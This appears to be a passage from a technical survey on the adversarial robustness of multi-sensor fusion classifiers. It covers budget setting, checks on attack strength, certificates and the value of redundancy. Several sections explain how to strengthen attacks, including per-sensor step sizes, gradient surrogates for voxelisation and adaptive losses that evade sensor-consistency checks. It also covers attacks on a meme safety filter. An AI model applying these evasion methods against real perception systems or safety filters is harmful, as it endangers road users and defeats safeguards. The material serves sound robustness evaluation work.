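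The volume under the surface can still summarize robustness in a single number. It ranks models the same way in any unit, because a change of unit multiplies every model's volume by the same factor. For this input, A and B tie, since the budgets each can withstand form a triangle of area 2. But the volume treats all pairs of budgets as equally likely, which is as implausible here as it was for the area under a curve.

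### How should the budgets be set?

A robustness surface avoids converting pixels into metres, but you still have to decide which attacks on different sensors count as equal before you can say that a model is weaker on one of them.

One way is to measure each change against the sensor's ordinary noise. If the camera's noise is typically 2/255 and the LiDAR's is 2 centimetres, a budget of four times the noise is 8/255 for the camera and 8 centimetres for the LiDAR. This makes sense if the attacker wants the changes to pass as normal errors. But it gives a noisier sensor a larger budget, so replacing a LiDAR with a cheaper one could make the same model look more vulnerable. Also, an attacker with a laser isn't limited to changes the size of the noise.

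The signal-to-noise ratio compares the size of the input x with the size of the perturbation δ. In decibels, it is 20 × log₁₀(‖x‖/‖δ‖), so a perturbation one hundredth the size of the input has a ratio of 40 decibels. This works well for sound and radio, where zero means no signal, but badly for LiDAR coordinates, which measure distance from the car. At 40 decibels, an attacker could typically move points 10 metres away by 10 centimetres and points 50 metres away by 50 centimetres, even though being farther away doesn't make a point easier to move.

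A researcher could also choose budgets that reduce the accuracy of single-sensor models equally. If a camera-only model loses half its accuracy at 2/255 and a LiDAR-only model loses half at 20 centimetres, these become the two budgets for the fused model. This avoids comparing pixel values with distances, but the result depends on which single-sensor models are used. If the camera-only model lost half its accuracy only at 4/255, the camera budget would double, and the same fused model would look less robust to camera perturbations.

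Budgets set by how much they damage the fused model can't be used to compare sensors, because every sensor would then look equally weak. Wang, Wu and colleagues made a related adjustment when they trained models on attacked inputs. They used a LiDAR budget of 0.3 metres for most models but 0.15 for AVOD, because its LiDAR input was more vulnerable. They suggest this is because AVOD uses a map of the scene from above, which preserves the shift of every point, while the other models use a depth map whose construction smooths out part of the shift. The lower budget may be sensible for training, but a test comparing the models' robustness should move the points by the same distance for all of them, because differences in how they process the points are part of what the test should measure.

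For decisions about safety, I think it is best to compare perturbations by what an attacker can physically do, such as the area a sticker can cover or the number of false points a laser can create. This comparison is meaningful even without a common unit because someone could carry out both attacks. However, the limits change with equipment and skill, and for some attacks nobody knows them. Xiang and colleagues, for example, describe adding their scattered points in the real world as an open question.

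Researchers can also reasonably give up on a common scale and compare models on one sensor at a time. To find out which sensor a model depends on, they can switch off each one in turn, which requires no common unit. *CRN* (2023) did this for a camera-radar detector of the same name, using average precision for cars, a score that rises as the detector finds more cars and falls as it raises more false alarms. The score was 68.8 with everything working, 43.8 with all the radars off and 12.8 with all the cameras off, so this model clearly depends more on its cameras.

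But false data from a sensor can reduce accuracy more than switching the sensor off. In the experiments of Yang, Wei and colleagues, removing the sound reduced accuracy to 23.0 per cent, while attacking it reduced accuracy to 11.0 per cent. For video, accuracy was lower when it was missing (48.0 per cent) than when it was attacked (61.6 per cent), so a larger perturbation budget for video might have done far more damage.

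### Are camera-radar models weaker on the camera side?

In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues published a study that depends heavily on this kind of comparison. They tested five camera-radar models on nuScenes, a dataset of driving scenes. Two, RADIANT and CRN, detect objects, and the other three estimate the distance to everything in view. None is strictly a fused classifier, but comparing sensors poses the same problem.

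The study altered the camera images in eight ways: three ordinary blurs, four motion blurs and a distortion from an extra lens. It altered the radar data in three ways, by adding errors to the measured distances, adding false points or removing real ones. Each alteration was applied at three strengths, to one sensor at a time. The table gives the largest change for each model, calculated from the study's results. Detection is measured by mean average precision, where lower is worse, and depth by mean absolute error, where higher is worse.

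| Model | Measure | Worst camera result | Worst radar result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT | Detection score | −26% | −4% |
| CRN | Detection score | −25% | −8% |
| RC-PDA | Depth error | +243% | +21% |
| Cam&mmWave | Depth error | +430% | +13% |
| DORN | Depth error | +353% | +17% |

(For RC-PDA, the camera results have two unlabelled rows. The table uses the one with the lower clean error, and the other gives a rise of 177 per cent.)

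Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models are much more vulnerable to camera attacks than to radar attacks, and that moderate camera attacks are enough to cause severe failures. They cite a 251 per cent rise in the error of depth models under the weakest vertical blur, but that figure comes from Cam&mmWave alone. The same blur raised DORN's error by 104 per cent and RC-PDA's by 48 per cent, which is still more than any radar perturbation did.

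They attribute the difference to how the models use their sensors. A camera image is dense and detailed, while the radar provides only scattered points, so the models rely mostly on the image. The detectors generally find possible objects in the image first and then keep only the radar points that match them. The models also learn to give unreliable radar points less weight. Depth models use the radar's distances more directly, which would explain why radar errors affect them more.

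This is plausible, and the experiment in which CRN's developers switched off its sensors supports it. But the new results can't establish how much weaker the camera side is, because the strengths of the camera and radar attacks have no common scale. The strongest vertical blur has a kernel size of 80, so it smears each point over about 80 pixels. The strongest radar attacks add a 200 per cent error to distances, add 50 per cent more points or remove 70 per cent of them. In the linear model, the damage from an attack on sensor i is εᵢ‖wᵢ‖, the attack's budget times the model's sensitivity to that sensor. The study shows that this product was larger for the camera. That could be because the models are more sensitive to the camera, because the camera attacks were larger, or both.

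Zhou and colleagues say they don't compare numerical strengths directly between types of camera attack, because the parameters mean different things. This objection is stronger for comparing blur with missing radar points.

The percentage of points removed is a poor measure of a perturbation's strength, even for radar alone. Removing half of CRN's radar points lowered its detection score by less than 2 per cent in the new study. In the *CRN* paper, switching off three of six radar views lowered the score for cars by 17 per cent. The two experiments used different scores and probably different versions of the model, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. But a gap would be expected if the missing points are scattered, because most objects then keep some of theirs, whereas switching off a view removes every point in one direction.

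A more serious limitation is that none of the perturbations was optimised against the models. Adding 10 per cent more radar points, all of them false, raised RADIANT's detection score from 0.380 to 0.386 and CRN's from 0.575 to 0.582. A worst-case attack can't improve a model, since the attacker could always do nothing. If the models discard radar points that don't match an object in the image, badly placed false points will have little effect. An attacker who knew this could place them close to real objects, where the models would be more likely to use them. The study therefore doesn't show whether the radar side is robust to optimised attacks. The camera attacks weren't worst-case either, so with optimised attacks the gap between the sensors could shrink or grow.

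Another problem is that the clean results differ between the camera and radar experiments. CRN's detection score without an attack is 0.473 in the camera results and 0.575 in the radar results. The second score and its average position error match those that the *CRN* paper reports on the nuScenes test set with the ConvNeXt-B image network. RADIANT's clean score is 0.363 in one set of results and 0.380 in the other, and only Cam&mmWave has the same score in both. The researchers may have used different versions of the models or different parts of the dataset.

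The percentages in the table are still valid, since each compares an attacked result with its own baseline. But the camera and radar figures for CRN may describe two different models. Its two baselines differ by 0.102, more than twice the largest fall from any radar attack (0.045). Comparing a radar result with the camera baseline would therefore make it look as if the attack had improved CRN's performance.

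However, Zhou and colleagues altered only images from the front camera, while CRN uses six cameras around the car. The radar percentages seem to apply to the whole point cloud. If so, the camera attacks could alter less of the input and still did more damage. Altering only one camera's images might also explain why the detectors' scores hardly fell further between the medium and strongest blurs, since the other five cameras still worked.

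Zhou and colleagues limit their claim about radar to the perturbations they evaluated. They leave joint attacks to future work, and they tested no early-fusion models because they found none with public code. Their results give good reason to believe that blurring the camera harms these models more than thinning or randomly corrupting the radar. Showing that the camera side is weaker in general would require optimising attacks on both sensors of the same model, with budgets based on what an attacker could do to each.

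## Is the model robust, or was the attack weak?

A successful attack proves that a model has a weakness, because anyone can feed it the altered input and see the wrong label. If an attack fails, either no perturbation within the budget works or the search missed one that does. The accuracy that researchers measure under attack is therefore only an upper bound on the accuracy that would remain against a perfect attacker. As Scionis and colleagues point out, high accuracy under attack can come from a strong defence or a weak attack, and the figure alone doesn't show which.

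Researchers have many times mistaken a weak attack for a robust model. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that most proposed defences soon turned out to have incorrect or incomplete evaluations. If a paper reports 99 per cent accuracy for a defence and a later attack cuts it to 80, they say, then the accuracy is 80 and the original result was wrong. They also estimated that for every ten papers proposing defences, only one aimed to re-test earlier ones. Many published figures have therefore probably never been checked by anyone who wanted to break the model.

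### The nesting test

Suppose threat model T allows every perturbation that threat model S allows, and perhaps more. A model withstands T on some input only if it stays correct under every perturbation in T. Since these include all the perturbations in S, it must also withstand S on that input. Counting over the test set gives

true accuracy under T ≤ true accuracy under S.

Many pairs of threat models nest in this way:

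- A larger budget includes every perturbation within a smaller one, so success can't fall as ε grows.
- A joint attacker can leave all but one sensor clean, so a joint attack can't do worse than a single-sensor attack with the same budgets.
- An attacker with full knowledge of the model can run any black-box attack.
- On a 32×32 colour image, changing every value by at most 8/255 gives an L2 size of at most 1.74. True accuracy under an L2 budget of 1.74 therefore can't exceed true accuracy under an L∞ budget of 8/255.

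Real attacks can violate these rules, and a violation proves that the search failed. Suppose a camera attack breaks 40 of 100 scenes that the model initially got right, and a joint attack with the same camera budget plus a LiDAR budget breaks 32. The 40 altered images, paired with clean LiDAR data, are all valid joint attacks, so the true joint accuracy is at most 60 per cent, not 68. A 2020 study of fusion models reported a joint attack that did less damage than an attack on the image alone.

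Results for individual scenes are more informative than the totals. If 25 scenes appear on both lists, the joint search missed 15 that it should have broken, and the two attacks together broke 47, so the accuracy is at most 53 per cent. Even if the joint attack had broken 45 scenes, more than the other attack's 40, it could still have missed several of those 40.

If the model is deterministic and both attacks use the same inputs, a violation needs no significance test. If the inputs differ or the model's output is random, a violation could be due to chance. Finding no violations is weak evidence, because an attack that never succeeds at any budget also produces none.

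### Other checks on an attack

Carlini and colleagues give a long list of further checks. These are the most useful for a fused classifier:

- With an unlimited budget on every sensor, the attack should always succeed.
- An attack with many steps should beat a single-step attack.
- A white-box attack should beat transfer attacks and attacks that use no gradients. If it doesn't, the model may be masking its gradients, which means that they no longer point towards perturbations that work, even though such perturbations exist.
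- Random noise of the same size should do less damage than the attack. Carlini and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 random tries per input.
- Doubling the number of steps should not raise the success rate. At an L∞ budget of 8/255, white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet generally settle within 100 to 1,000 steps, but in some cases researchers have needed a million.
- Searching from ten or more random starting points should not change the result much.
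- The attack should break a similar model that lacks the defence. If it can't, the attack itself is probably faulty.

Taking the worst result for each input over a pool of different attacks tightens the upper bound further.

Carlini and colleagues warn that their list is neither necessary nor sufficient, so a useless defence could pass every item. With several sensors, the checks can also miss problems if researchers look only at the overall success rate. The rate may stop rising because the camera perturbation has settled, even though the LiDAR perturbation has barely changed. Recording how much of each sensor's budget the attack uses would reveal this.

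### Why joint attacks fail on fusion models

A joint search can go wrong in ways that a search on one image can't. The simplest mistake is to use the same step size for sensors with different scales. Suppose the camera budget is 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, the LiDAR budget is 0.3 metres, and PGD takes ten steps of 0.003 on both. The camera values can reach the edge of their budget, but the LiDAR values can move by at most 0.03 metres, a tenth of the LiDAR budget. With steps of 0.03, the LiDAR values can also reach the edge of their budget, but each camera step is as large as the whole camera budget.

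One sensor's gradient can also be so much larger than another's that the attack barely perturbs the second sensor's input. If an L2 attack scales both gradients by the same factor and the camera's is 100 times as large, the LiDAR perturbation moves only a hundredth as far as the camera perturbation. L∞ attacks avoid this problem by using only the signs of the gradient.

The gradients can also conflict, as *Band Together* (2026) found in a recommender system that uses images and text. The gradients for the two inputs came from different groups of users, so adding them pushed the perturbations in conflicting directions and weakened the joint attack. It is unclear whether this happens often with cameras and LiDAR, since an attack on a fused classifier tries to change one label rather than influence many users.

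#### Gates

Some fusion models use gates to set how much they rely on each sensor, and a gate can reduce a sensor's gradient to zero. Suppose a model computes a camera score c and a LiDAR score l, and outputs "car" if the larger one is above 0.5. On a scene with c = 0.9 and l = 0.8, only the camera score affects the output, so the LiDAR gradient is zero. If an attack can change each score by up to 0.5, a single-step attack lowers c to 0.4 but leaves l at 0.8, and the model still outputs "car". An attack with small steps lowers c until it drops below l, then lowers l as well, and can bring both below 0.5.

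#### Steps without a useful gradient

LiDAR models often sort points into a grid of three-dimensional cells, called voxels, before the neural network processes them. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) explains that this blocks gradient attacks because a point is either inside a cell or outside it, so a tiny movement usually changes nothing and the gradient is zero. Rounding a projected LiDAR point to the nearest camera pixel causes the same problem. PGD may then leave the LiDAR data almost unchanged, and the model will look robust to LiDAR attacks.

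The paper replaced the yes-or-no rule with a smooth one that gives each point a degree of membership in the eight nearest cells. In one example, a simple version gave a point a membership of only 0.504 in the cell that contained it. A steeper curve raised the value to 1.0, matching the real rule, and still provided a gradient.

The quality of the approximation matters because the attack has to fool the real model. *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) found that small differences between approximate and real grid features made attacks harder to transfer to the real system. Carlini and colleagues recommend running the exact model forwards and using the approximation only to compute gradients. *Adaptive LiDAR Scanning* (2025) uses this approach to train a camera-LiDAR detector. The forward pass sorts the points into voxels as usual, and the backward pass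 gives each point the gradient of the voxel with the nearest centre, multiplied by a constant.

#### Dividing the budget badly

If the sensors share a total budget, the attacker can split it unequally. *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the split matters for models that combine video, sound and text. The attacks changed the features extracted from each input rather than the raw data. The stronger attack estimates each input's vulnerability by multiplying the size of its features by the size of its gradient, and gives more of the budget to the most vulnerable input.

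They tried both versions of PGD on four models trained by different methods to resist attacks. The dataset was CMU-MOSEI, a collection of video clips for recognising sentiment.

| Training method | Accuracy, equal split | Accuracy, adjusted split |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 55.8% | 55.1% |
| FGSM-EP | 63.8% | 58.9% |
| FGSM-MEP | 63.8% | 58.7% |
| FGSM-PCO | 61.7% | 53.6% |

The stronger attack changes the ranking as well as the accuracies. With an equal split, the FGSM-PCO model is about six points better than the FGSM-RS model, but with the adjusted split it is 1.5 points worse. The true accuracies could be lower still, because each PGD run took ten steps of a tenth of the budget, and the perturbation could reach the edge of its budget only if every step went in the same direction. The result also assumes that the attacker can move budget between inputs, which an attacker with a fixed limit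 on each sensor can't do.

The same study contains a case of false robustness. Zhang and colleagues set each budget as a fraction of the size of the features, and tried a training method that penalised feature size multiplied by gradient size. Combined with FGSM-PCO, this method gave 72.8 per cent accuracy under attack, compared with 65.6 per cent for their main method. But when they attacked the inputs instead of the features, accuracy was 2.8 per cent for the penalised model and 53.7 per cent for the main one. They suspect the penalised model had overfitted to the original attack's constraint. The feature attack had hardly reduced that model's accuracy, which was a warning sign.

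#### Filters and consistency checks

Some fusion models filter out data that seem unreliable, or raise an alarm when the sensors disagree. Ordinary attacks tend to fail against such models because they are not designed to evade these defences. Carlini and colleagues therefore insist on adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence, and consider tests with non-adaptive attacks to have very limited value. The radar attacks by Zhou and colleagues, for example, were not designed to get past the models' filters, so they show only that the filters can handle radar errors not tailored to them.

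An adaptive attack on a consistency check must make the sensors agree on something false. *Cross-Modal Phantom* did this by adding a fake object to the camera image and a matching cluster of LiDAR points at the same 3D position. The researchers inserted both into recorded data rather than building the projector and laser that a real attack would need. Still, their high success rate suggests that agreement between sensors is poor evidence that the inputs are genuine.

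If a model can reject suspicious inputs, the attack should count as successful only when the model accepts the input and labels it wrongly. The attacker can add a term to the loss that penalises disagreement between the sensors:

maximise L − λ × disagreement,

where λ sets how much weight the check gets. Trying several values of λ matters, because a value that is too low triggers the alarm and one that is too high leaves the label unchanged. Researchers should also report how many clean inputs the model rejects, since a model that rejects everything can't be fooled.

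### How to strengthen the joint search

Most of these failures are easy to fix. The attacker should give each sensor its own step size, set as a fraction of that sensor's budget, and scale each sensor's gradient separately. Alternating between sensors can help if their gradients conflict or a gate suppresses one of them. If a processing step has no useful gradient, the attacker can approximate one or use a method that needs only the model's outputs. The attacker should then confirm every success on the unmodified model.

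The joint search should start from the best single-sensor result as well as from the clean input. If the attacker keeps the most damaging perturbation found, the joint attack then does at least as well as the single-sensor attacks on every input. The nesting test will therefore always pass and can no longer detect a poor search. Researchers can still detect one by recording how often the search from the clean input fails on scenes that a single-sensor attack broke.

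### Certificates: a lower bound

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation in a stated set changes the prediction. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the model is correct and has such a guarantee. For the same model, inputs and threat model,

certified accuracy ≤ true accuracy under attack ≤ measured accuracy under attack.

If the two bounds are close, we know the true value approximately. If they are far apart, the attack may be weak, the certificate may be too loose, or both.

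The most widely used method for large networks is randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues developed for L2 perturbations. It turns an ordinary classifier into a smoothed one as follows:

1. Make many copies of the input and add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each.
2. Classify every copy and return the most common label.
3. From the votes, calculate a lower confidence limit p on the true share of noisy copies that get this label.
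4. If p is above one half, guarantee the label for every perturbation with an L2 size below r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a share p of the standard normal distribution lies. It is 0 for p = 0.5 and about 2.05 for p = 0.98.

The guarantee works because the clouds of noisy copies before and after a small perturbation overlap heavily, so the votes can't change much, whatever the classifier does. For a perturbation of size ‖δ‖, the share can't fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ). With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.98, a perturbation of size 0.25 can lower the share to 85 per cent at worst, and the label can't change until the perturbation reaches a size of about 0.51.

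With two sensors, each can have its own noise level. Dividing each sensor's values by its σ gives both the same noise, so the guarantee becomes

√( (‖δ₁‖/σ₁)² + (‖δ₂‖/σ₂)² ) < Φ⁻¹(p).

The units cancel, so pixel values are never added to metres. Suppose the camera noise is 0.25, the LiDAR noise is 0.1 metres and p is again 0.98. A camera perturbation of 0.3 combined with a LiDAR perturbation of 0.15 metres gives 1.92, which is below 2.05, so the label is safe. But this LiDAR perturbation is tiny, equivalent to moving 100 points by 1.5 centimetres each.

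Calculating the radius r for every test input gives a certified-accuracy curve, which shows the share of inputs that are classified correctly and have a radius above each perturbation budget. More noise usually extends the curve to larger perturbations but lowers accuracy on small ones. The number of samples also limits the curve. Even if 10,000 noisy copies of an input all get the same label, p is about 0.9993 at 99.9 per cent confidence, and the radius can't exceed about 3.2σ. Every model's curve is zero beyond that radius, so the drop there doesn't show how easily an attacker could succeed.

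### COMMIT: certificates for camera and LiDAR

In *COMMIT*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced the first certificates for camera-LiDAR fusion. They considered an attacker who rotates the car ahead by up to 30 degrees or changes its distance within a range of 10 to 15 metres. The camera and LiDAR data then change together, as they would for a real car.

The models in COMMIT are detectors, which output a confidence score and a box around the car instead of a single label. COMMIT adds noise to both sensors' inputs and takes the median of each output. If the combined perturbation equals one noise unit in the formula above, the median confidence after the perturbation can't fall below the 16th percentile of the confidence scores before it.

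Rotating a car by 30 degrees changes too many pixels for one guarantee of this kind. Huang and colleagues therefore divided the range into intervals of 0.1 degrees, used 1,000 noisy samples for each, and combined the guarantees to cover every angle. They attacked the smoothed models by trying angles 0.01 degrees apart and keeping the worst result.

The table gives results for two fusion detectors, CLOCs and FocalsConv. "Detection" is the share of scenes in which the model's confidence in the car stays above 0.8. "Box" is the share in which the predicted and true boxes overlap by more than half of their combined volume.

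| Smoothed model and change | Measure | Under attack (upper bound) | Certified (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FocalsConv, up to 30° | Detection | 100% | 100% |
| CLOCs, up to 30° | Detection | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| CLOCs, up to 30° | Box | 98.4% | 53.2% |
| FocalsConv, up to 10° | Box | 100% | 0% |
| FocalsConv, up to 15° | Box | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs, 10 to 15 metres | Detection | 83.9% | 61.3% |
| FocalsConv, 10 to 12 metres | Detection | 96.8% | 4.8% |

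For detection under rotation, the bounds meet. They also show that FocalsConv does better than CLOCs on these scenes, since its worst possible result (100 per cent) is above CLOCs' best possible result (50 per cent). For FocalsConv's boxes under rotations of up to 10 degrees, the bounds rule out no value. Most of the 45-point gap for CLOCs' boxes at 30 degrees probably comes from a conservative certificate. The attacker has only one number to choose and tried about 6,000 values, so the search is unlikely to have missed much.

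A certificate applies only to the smoothed model. Without smoothing, CLOCs' detection rate under rotations of up to 30 degrees was 3.2 per cent, far below the 50 per cent certified for the smoothed model.

The guarantees cover only rotating or moving one car, not stickers or false LiDAR points. The data come from the CARLA driving simulator, with images of only 64 by 87 pixels and 62 scenes for each type of change. CLOCs' certified 53.2 per cent is 33 of these scenes, so even if they were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 41 to 66 per cent. The method also assumes that, within a small enough interval, the input changes most at the interval's ends. Huang and colleagues checked this by experiment but didn't prove it.

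### MMCert: counting altered elements

*MMCert*, by Wang and colleagues, votes over small random samples of the input instead of noisy copies of it. For emotion recognition, each sample contained 5 of the 108 video frames and 1,000 of the 79,380 audio frames.

The idea is simple for an attacker who modifies frames. Let R be the chance that a sample misses every altered frame. Samples that miss them all give the same vote as before, so the attacker can change at most a share 1 − R of the votes. Each changed vote can take one from the winning label and give it to the runner-up. The winner is therefore safe if

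winner's share − runner-up's share ≥ 2(1 − R).

With eight altered frames in each input, R is about 0.61, so the winner needs a lead of 78 percentage points. *MMCert* reached that lead on more than 40 per cent of test inputs. Randomised ablation, an older method, puts all the frames into one list before sampling. This gives an R of about 0.54 and requires a lead of 92 points, which the method reached on none of the test inputs.

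With ten altered frames in each input, *MMCert* needs a lead of 93 points, and its certified accuracy was zero. But the study used only 100 samples per input, so no model could have passed, however robust it was. With eight possible emotions, even a unanimous vote shows only that the winner's true share is at least about 91 per cent at the study's confidence level. The same limit explains the zero for randomised ablation at eight frames, so more samples might have narrowed the difference between the methods.

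The kind of change matters too. The formulas in *MMCert* require a lead of 93 points if the attacker modifies ten frames of each type, 78 if the attacker adds ten and 46 if the attacker deletes ten. The certified accuracies were zero, more than 40 per cent and more than 60 per cent respectively. Wang and colleagues conclude that modification is the strongest attack, but these guarantees show only that it is the hardest to certify against, which is weaker evidence about what a real attacker could achieve.

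They also certified a model that finds the road in camera and depth images, giving a separate guarantee for each pixel's label. When the attacker could change more pixels in the depth image, sampling fewer pixels there and more from the camera helped. A sample is then more likely to miss all the altered pixels, but this can reduce accuracy if the model needs the depth data.

### Certificates for different kinds of input

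COMMIT deals with continuous changes and *MMCert* with counts of altered elements. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a single certificate for an attacker who does both, making an L2 change to one input and altering a limited number of items in another.

Delattre and colleagues prove that separate certificates for each input can't simply be combined, much as single-sensor attacks can't show how a model performs under a joint attack. They tested their method on a safety filter for memes, using examples in which the picture and text are harmless alone but harmful together. *MMCert*-style sampling certified none of these examples, because too few of the partial samples still looked harmful.

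With the new method, the average certified image radius was 3.76 when the attacker could also add one token (a word or part of a word) to the text, and 3.99 when the attacker could change only the image. These radii are large partly because of the decision rule. The filter flags a meme if more than about 1 in 22,000 noisy copies look harmful, instead of requiring a majority. If half of the copies look harmful, the image-only radius is 3.9σ under this rule and zero under a majority vote.

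Delattre and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack that targeted the smoothed filter's probability of answering "safe". It broke none of the guarantees and did not come close to fooling the filter, even with three times the certified image budget. The filter may be much more robust than its certificate shows, but the test covered only 20 examples and 20 rounds of the attack, so a longer search might succeed.

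The joint certificate took about 500 seconds per input on an H100 GPU, compared with 156 seconds for the image alone. Delattre and colleagues name multi-sensor fusion as a possible application but tested the method only on memes, other image-text pairs and a table of census data.

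## Does adding a sensor make a classifier harder to fool?

Engineers who add a sensor for safety usually count on redundancy. If a camera, a LiDAR and a radar all show the same car and someone alters the camera image, the model should still recognize the car from the other two sensors. But each new sensor also gives attackers another input to alter. False LiDAR points, for example, can only fool a model that uses LiDAR.

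Adding sensors can make a classifier harder or easier to fool, depending on which single sensor it is compared with. Suppose a model takes the majority result from three sensors, each of which gives a correct yes-or-no result 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Without an attack, the model is right 89.6 per cent of the time. An attacker who controls one sensor can always make its result wrong, so the model is right only when both of the others are, which happens 64 per cent of the time. That is better than relying on the attacked sensor alone, which would always be wrong, but worse than relying on a single clean sensor, which would be right 80 per cent of the time.

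Most fused models combine the sensors' scores or features instead of taking a majority vote, so one sensor can have much more influence than the others. If two clean sensors each add 2 to the score for the right label and an altered one subtracts 10, the total is −6 and the model is wrong.

For a linear model, we can say exactly when a second sensor helps. Suppose it raises the margin on some input by m₂, its weights have the L2 norm ‖w₂‖, and the first sensor's weights stay the same. If the attacker can alter only the first sensor, the second one helps whenever m₂ is positive. If the attacker can alter both, with a budget of ε₂ on the second, adding it helps only if

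m₂ > ε₂‖w₂‖.

In other words, the new sensor has to add more to the margin than the attacker can take away through it.

### Three baselines

A fused model's accuracy may fall sharply under attack, but a model with fewer sensors might have fallen even further. Three baselines help to interpret the result:

- The clean fused model shows how much accuracy the attack costs.
- A single-sensor model under the same attack shows whether the other sensors helped. If an attack on the camera leaves a camera-only model with 10 per cent accuracy and a fused model with 40, they did.
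- The fused model with the attacked sensor removed shows whether the altered data did more harm than having no data from that sensor.

Researchers can remove a sensor by switching it off in a trained model or by training a new model without it. Training a new model is fairer, because a network trained only on complete data may perform badly when a sensor's input is missing.

Early work did not always include these baselines. *Investigating Vulnerability to Adversarial Examples on Multimodal Data Fusion in Deep Learning* attacked a model that labels every pixel of a street scene from a colour and a thermal image. With PGD changes of up to 10 brightness levels out of 255, the model kept 53 per cent of its clean score when the colour image was attacked, 55 per cent when the thermal image was attacked and 35 per cent when both were. The paper concludes that fusion was as vulnerable as a single-sensor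 model, but it gives no results for one. At this budget, single-step FGSM did more damage than PGD in all three cases, which suggests that the PGD search was poor.

### One altered input against two clean ones

Yang and colleagues ran a much fuller test, with three tasks and three inputs for each. The first was to name the action in a kitchen video by getting both the verb (out of 126) and the noun (out of 331) right. The second was to find cars, pedestrians and cyclists in KITTI driving scenes, and the third was to judge whether a film reviewer's comments were positive or negative. The researchers altered one input at a time, using ten-step PGD with an L∞ budget for everything except text, where they replaced one word per sentence.

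The table gives accuracy in per cent for actions and sentiment, and average precision for cars.

| Task | Altered input | Budget | Standard fusion | Oracle | Consistency-trained fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | None | – | 30.2 | – | 31.4 |
| Actions | Video frames | 8/256 | 0.0 | 21.9 | 16.8 |
| Actions | Motion | 8/256 | 0.0 | 23.8 | 22.1 |
| Actions | Sound | 0.8 | 0.0 | 25.6 | 22.1 |
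| Cars | None | – | 93.5 | – | 90.6 |
| Cars | Camera image | 16/256 | 14.3 | 90.4 | 85.1 |
| Cars | LiDAR depth map | 16/256 | 1.6 | 93.2 | 87.8 |
| Cars | Stereo depth map | 16/256 | 3.6 | 92.8 | 89.8 |
| Sentiment | None | – | 79.8 | – | 82.0 |
| Sentiment | Video | 8/256 | 51.2 | 73.4 | 69.9 |
| Sentiment | Sound | 0.8 | 56.9 | 78.6 | 73.2 |
| Sentiment | Text | One word | 39.5 | 69.8 | 66.1 |

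Standard fusion joins the features from the three inputs and trains a network on the result. On the kitchen videos, an attack on any one input cut the fusion model's accuracy from 30.2 per cent to zero, so the two clean inputs gave no protection at these budgets. Altering one input also did more harm than leaving out two, since models trained on a single clean input still scored 18.7 per cent with video frames, 19.0 with motion and 12.1 with sound.

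Yang and colleagues also tested a design closer to voting, which averages the scores of three separately trained networks. The attack cut its accuracy from 27.6 per cent to zero, but the right verb was still among its top five predictions for 48 to 64 per cent of clips, depending on which input was altered. So the attack often moved the right answer down only a few places.

The attacker didn't need to know how the model combined its inputs. In a transfer test, the researchers built each perturbation against a classifier that used only one input but had the same feature extractor as the fused model. Accuracy on actions under standard fusion still fell below 0.5 per cent.

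The budgets have no common scale, so we can't tell from these results which input is weakest. The sound budget of 0.8 limits the change to each value of a spectrogram (a picture of how strong each pitch is over time), while 8/256, or about 0.03, limits the change to each pixel value. The results also cover only one budget per input, so we don't know how much smaller a perturbation would have been enough.

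### Learning which input to ignore

The oracle in the table is a model trained without the altered input. Yang and colleagues call it an oracle because using it requires knowing which input the attacker altered. Its accuracy on actions, between 21.9 and 25.6 per cent, shows how well a model can do with only the two clean inputs.

Their defence tries to work out which input to leave out:

1. A detector network compares the features from the three inputs. It gives a probability that each one is the altered input, and a probability that all three are clean.
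2. Four small fusion networks combine the features. Three of them each leave out a different input, and the fourth uses everything.
3. The model averages their outputs, weighted by the detector's probabilities.

The researchers trained the detector and the fusion networks on attacked inputs but left the feature extractors unchanged. Under adaptive attacks, the model's accuracy on actions was between 16.8 and 22.1 per cent, within about five points of the oracle. Accuracy on clean inputs did not fall. With a random detector, accuracy under attack returned to zero.

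The detector picked out the altered input in 73 to 89 per cent of attacked kitchen clips and 94 to 98 per cent of attacked driving scenes. Yang and colleagues attribute the higher rate for driving scenes to redundancy between the inputs. On KITTI, the driving dataset, each input alone was nearly enough to find cars, with an average precision between 87.0 and 92.9, so a mismatch was easier to spot. The unaltered inputs therefore often contained enough information to resist the attack, but standard training had not taught the models to use it.

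A model can beat the oracle, which the paper calls an empirical upper bound. Against the transfer attacks, the consistency-trained model scored 24.5, 25.6 and 27.1 per cent on actions, compared with the oracle's 21.9, 23.8 and 25.6. The oracle ignores the altered input entirely, though that input can still contain useful information.

The paper's comparison of two sentiment models under an attack on the sound is unreliable. The model trained end to end on attacked inputs scored 74.4 per cent under attack, slightly above the consistency-trained model's 73.2 per cent. But it scored only 61.2 per cent on clean inputs, and a worst-case attack can't raise accuracy, so the 74.4 per cent must be too high.

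The defence also assumes that the attacker alters only one input. An attacker who altered two inputs to point to the same wrong answer might make the clean one look like the odd one out. The researchers left such attacks to future work.

### Adding sound to a video model

Tian and Xu (2021), in *Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?*, provide all three baselines. They trained models on video, sound or both to recognise musical instruments in the MIT-MUSIC dataset and human activities in Kinetics-Sounds. Their results under FGSM show the effect of adding sound to a video-only model.

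| Altered input | MIT-MUSIC, video only | MIT-MUSIC, video and sound | Kinetics-Sounds, video only | Kinetics-Sounds, video and sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 88.5% | 66.1% | 72.4% |
| Video | 11.5% | 45.2% | 18.7% | 26.4% |
| Sound | 81.7% | 51.9% | 66.1% | 36.4% |
| Both | 11.5% | 15.4% | 18.7% | 8.1% |

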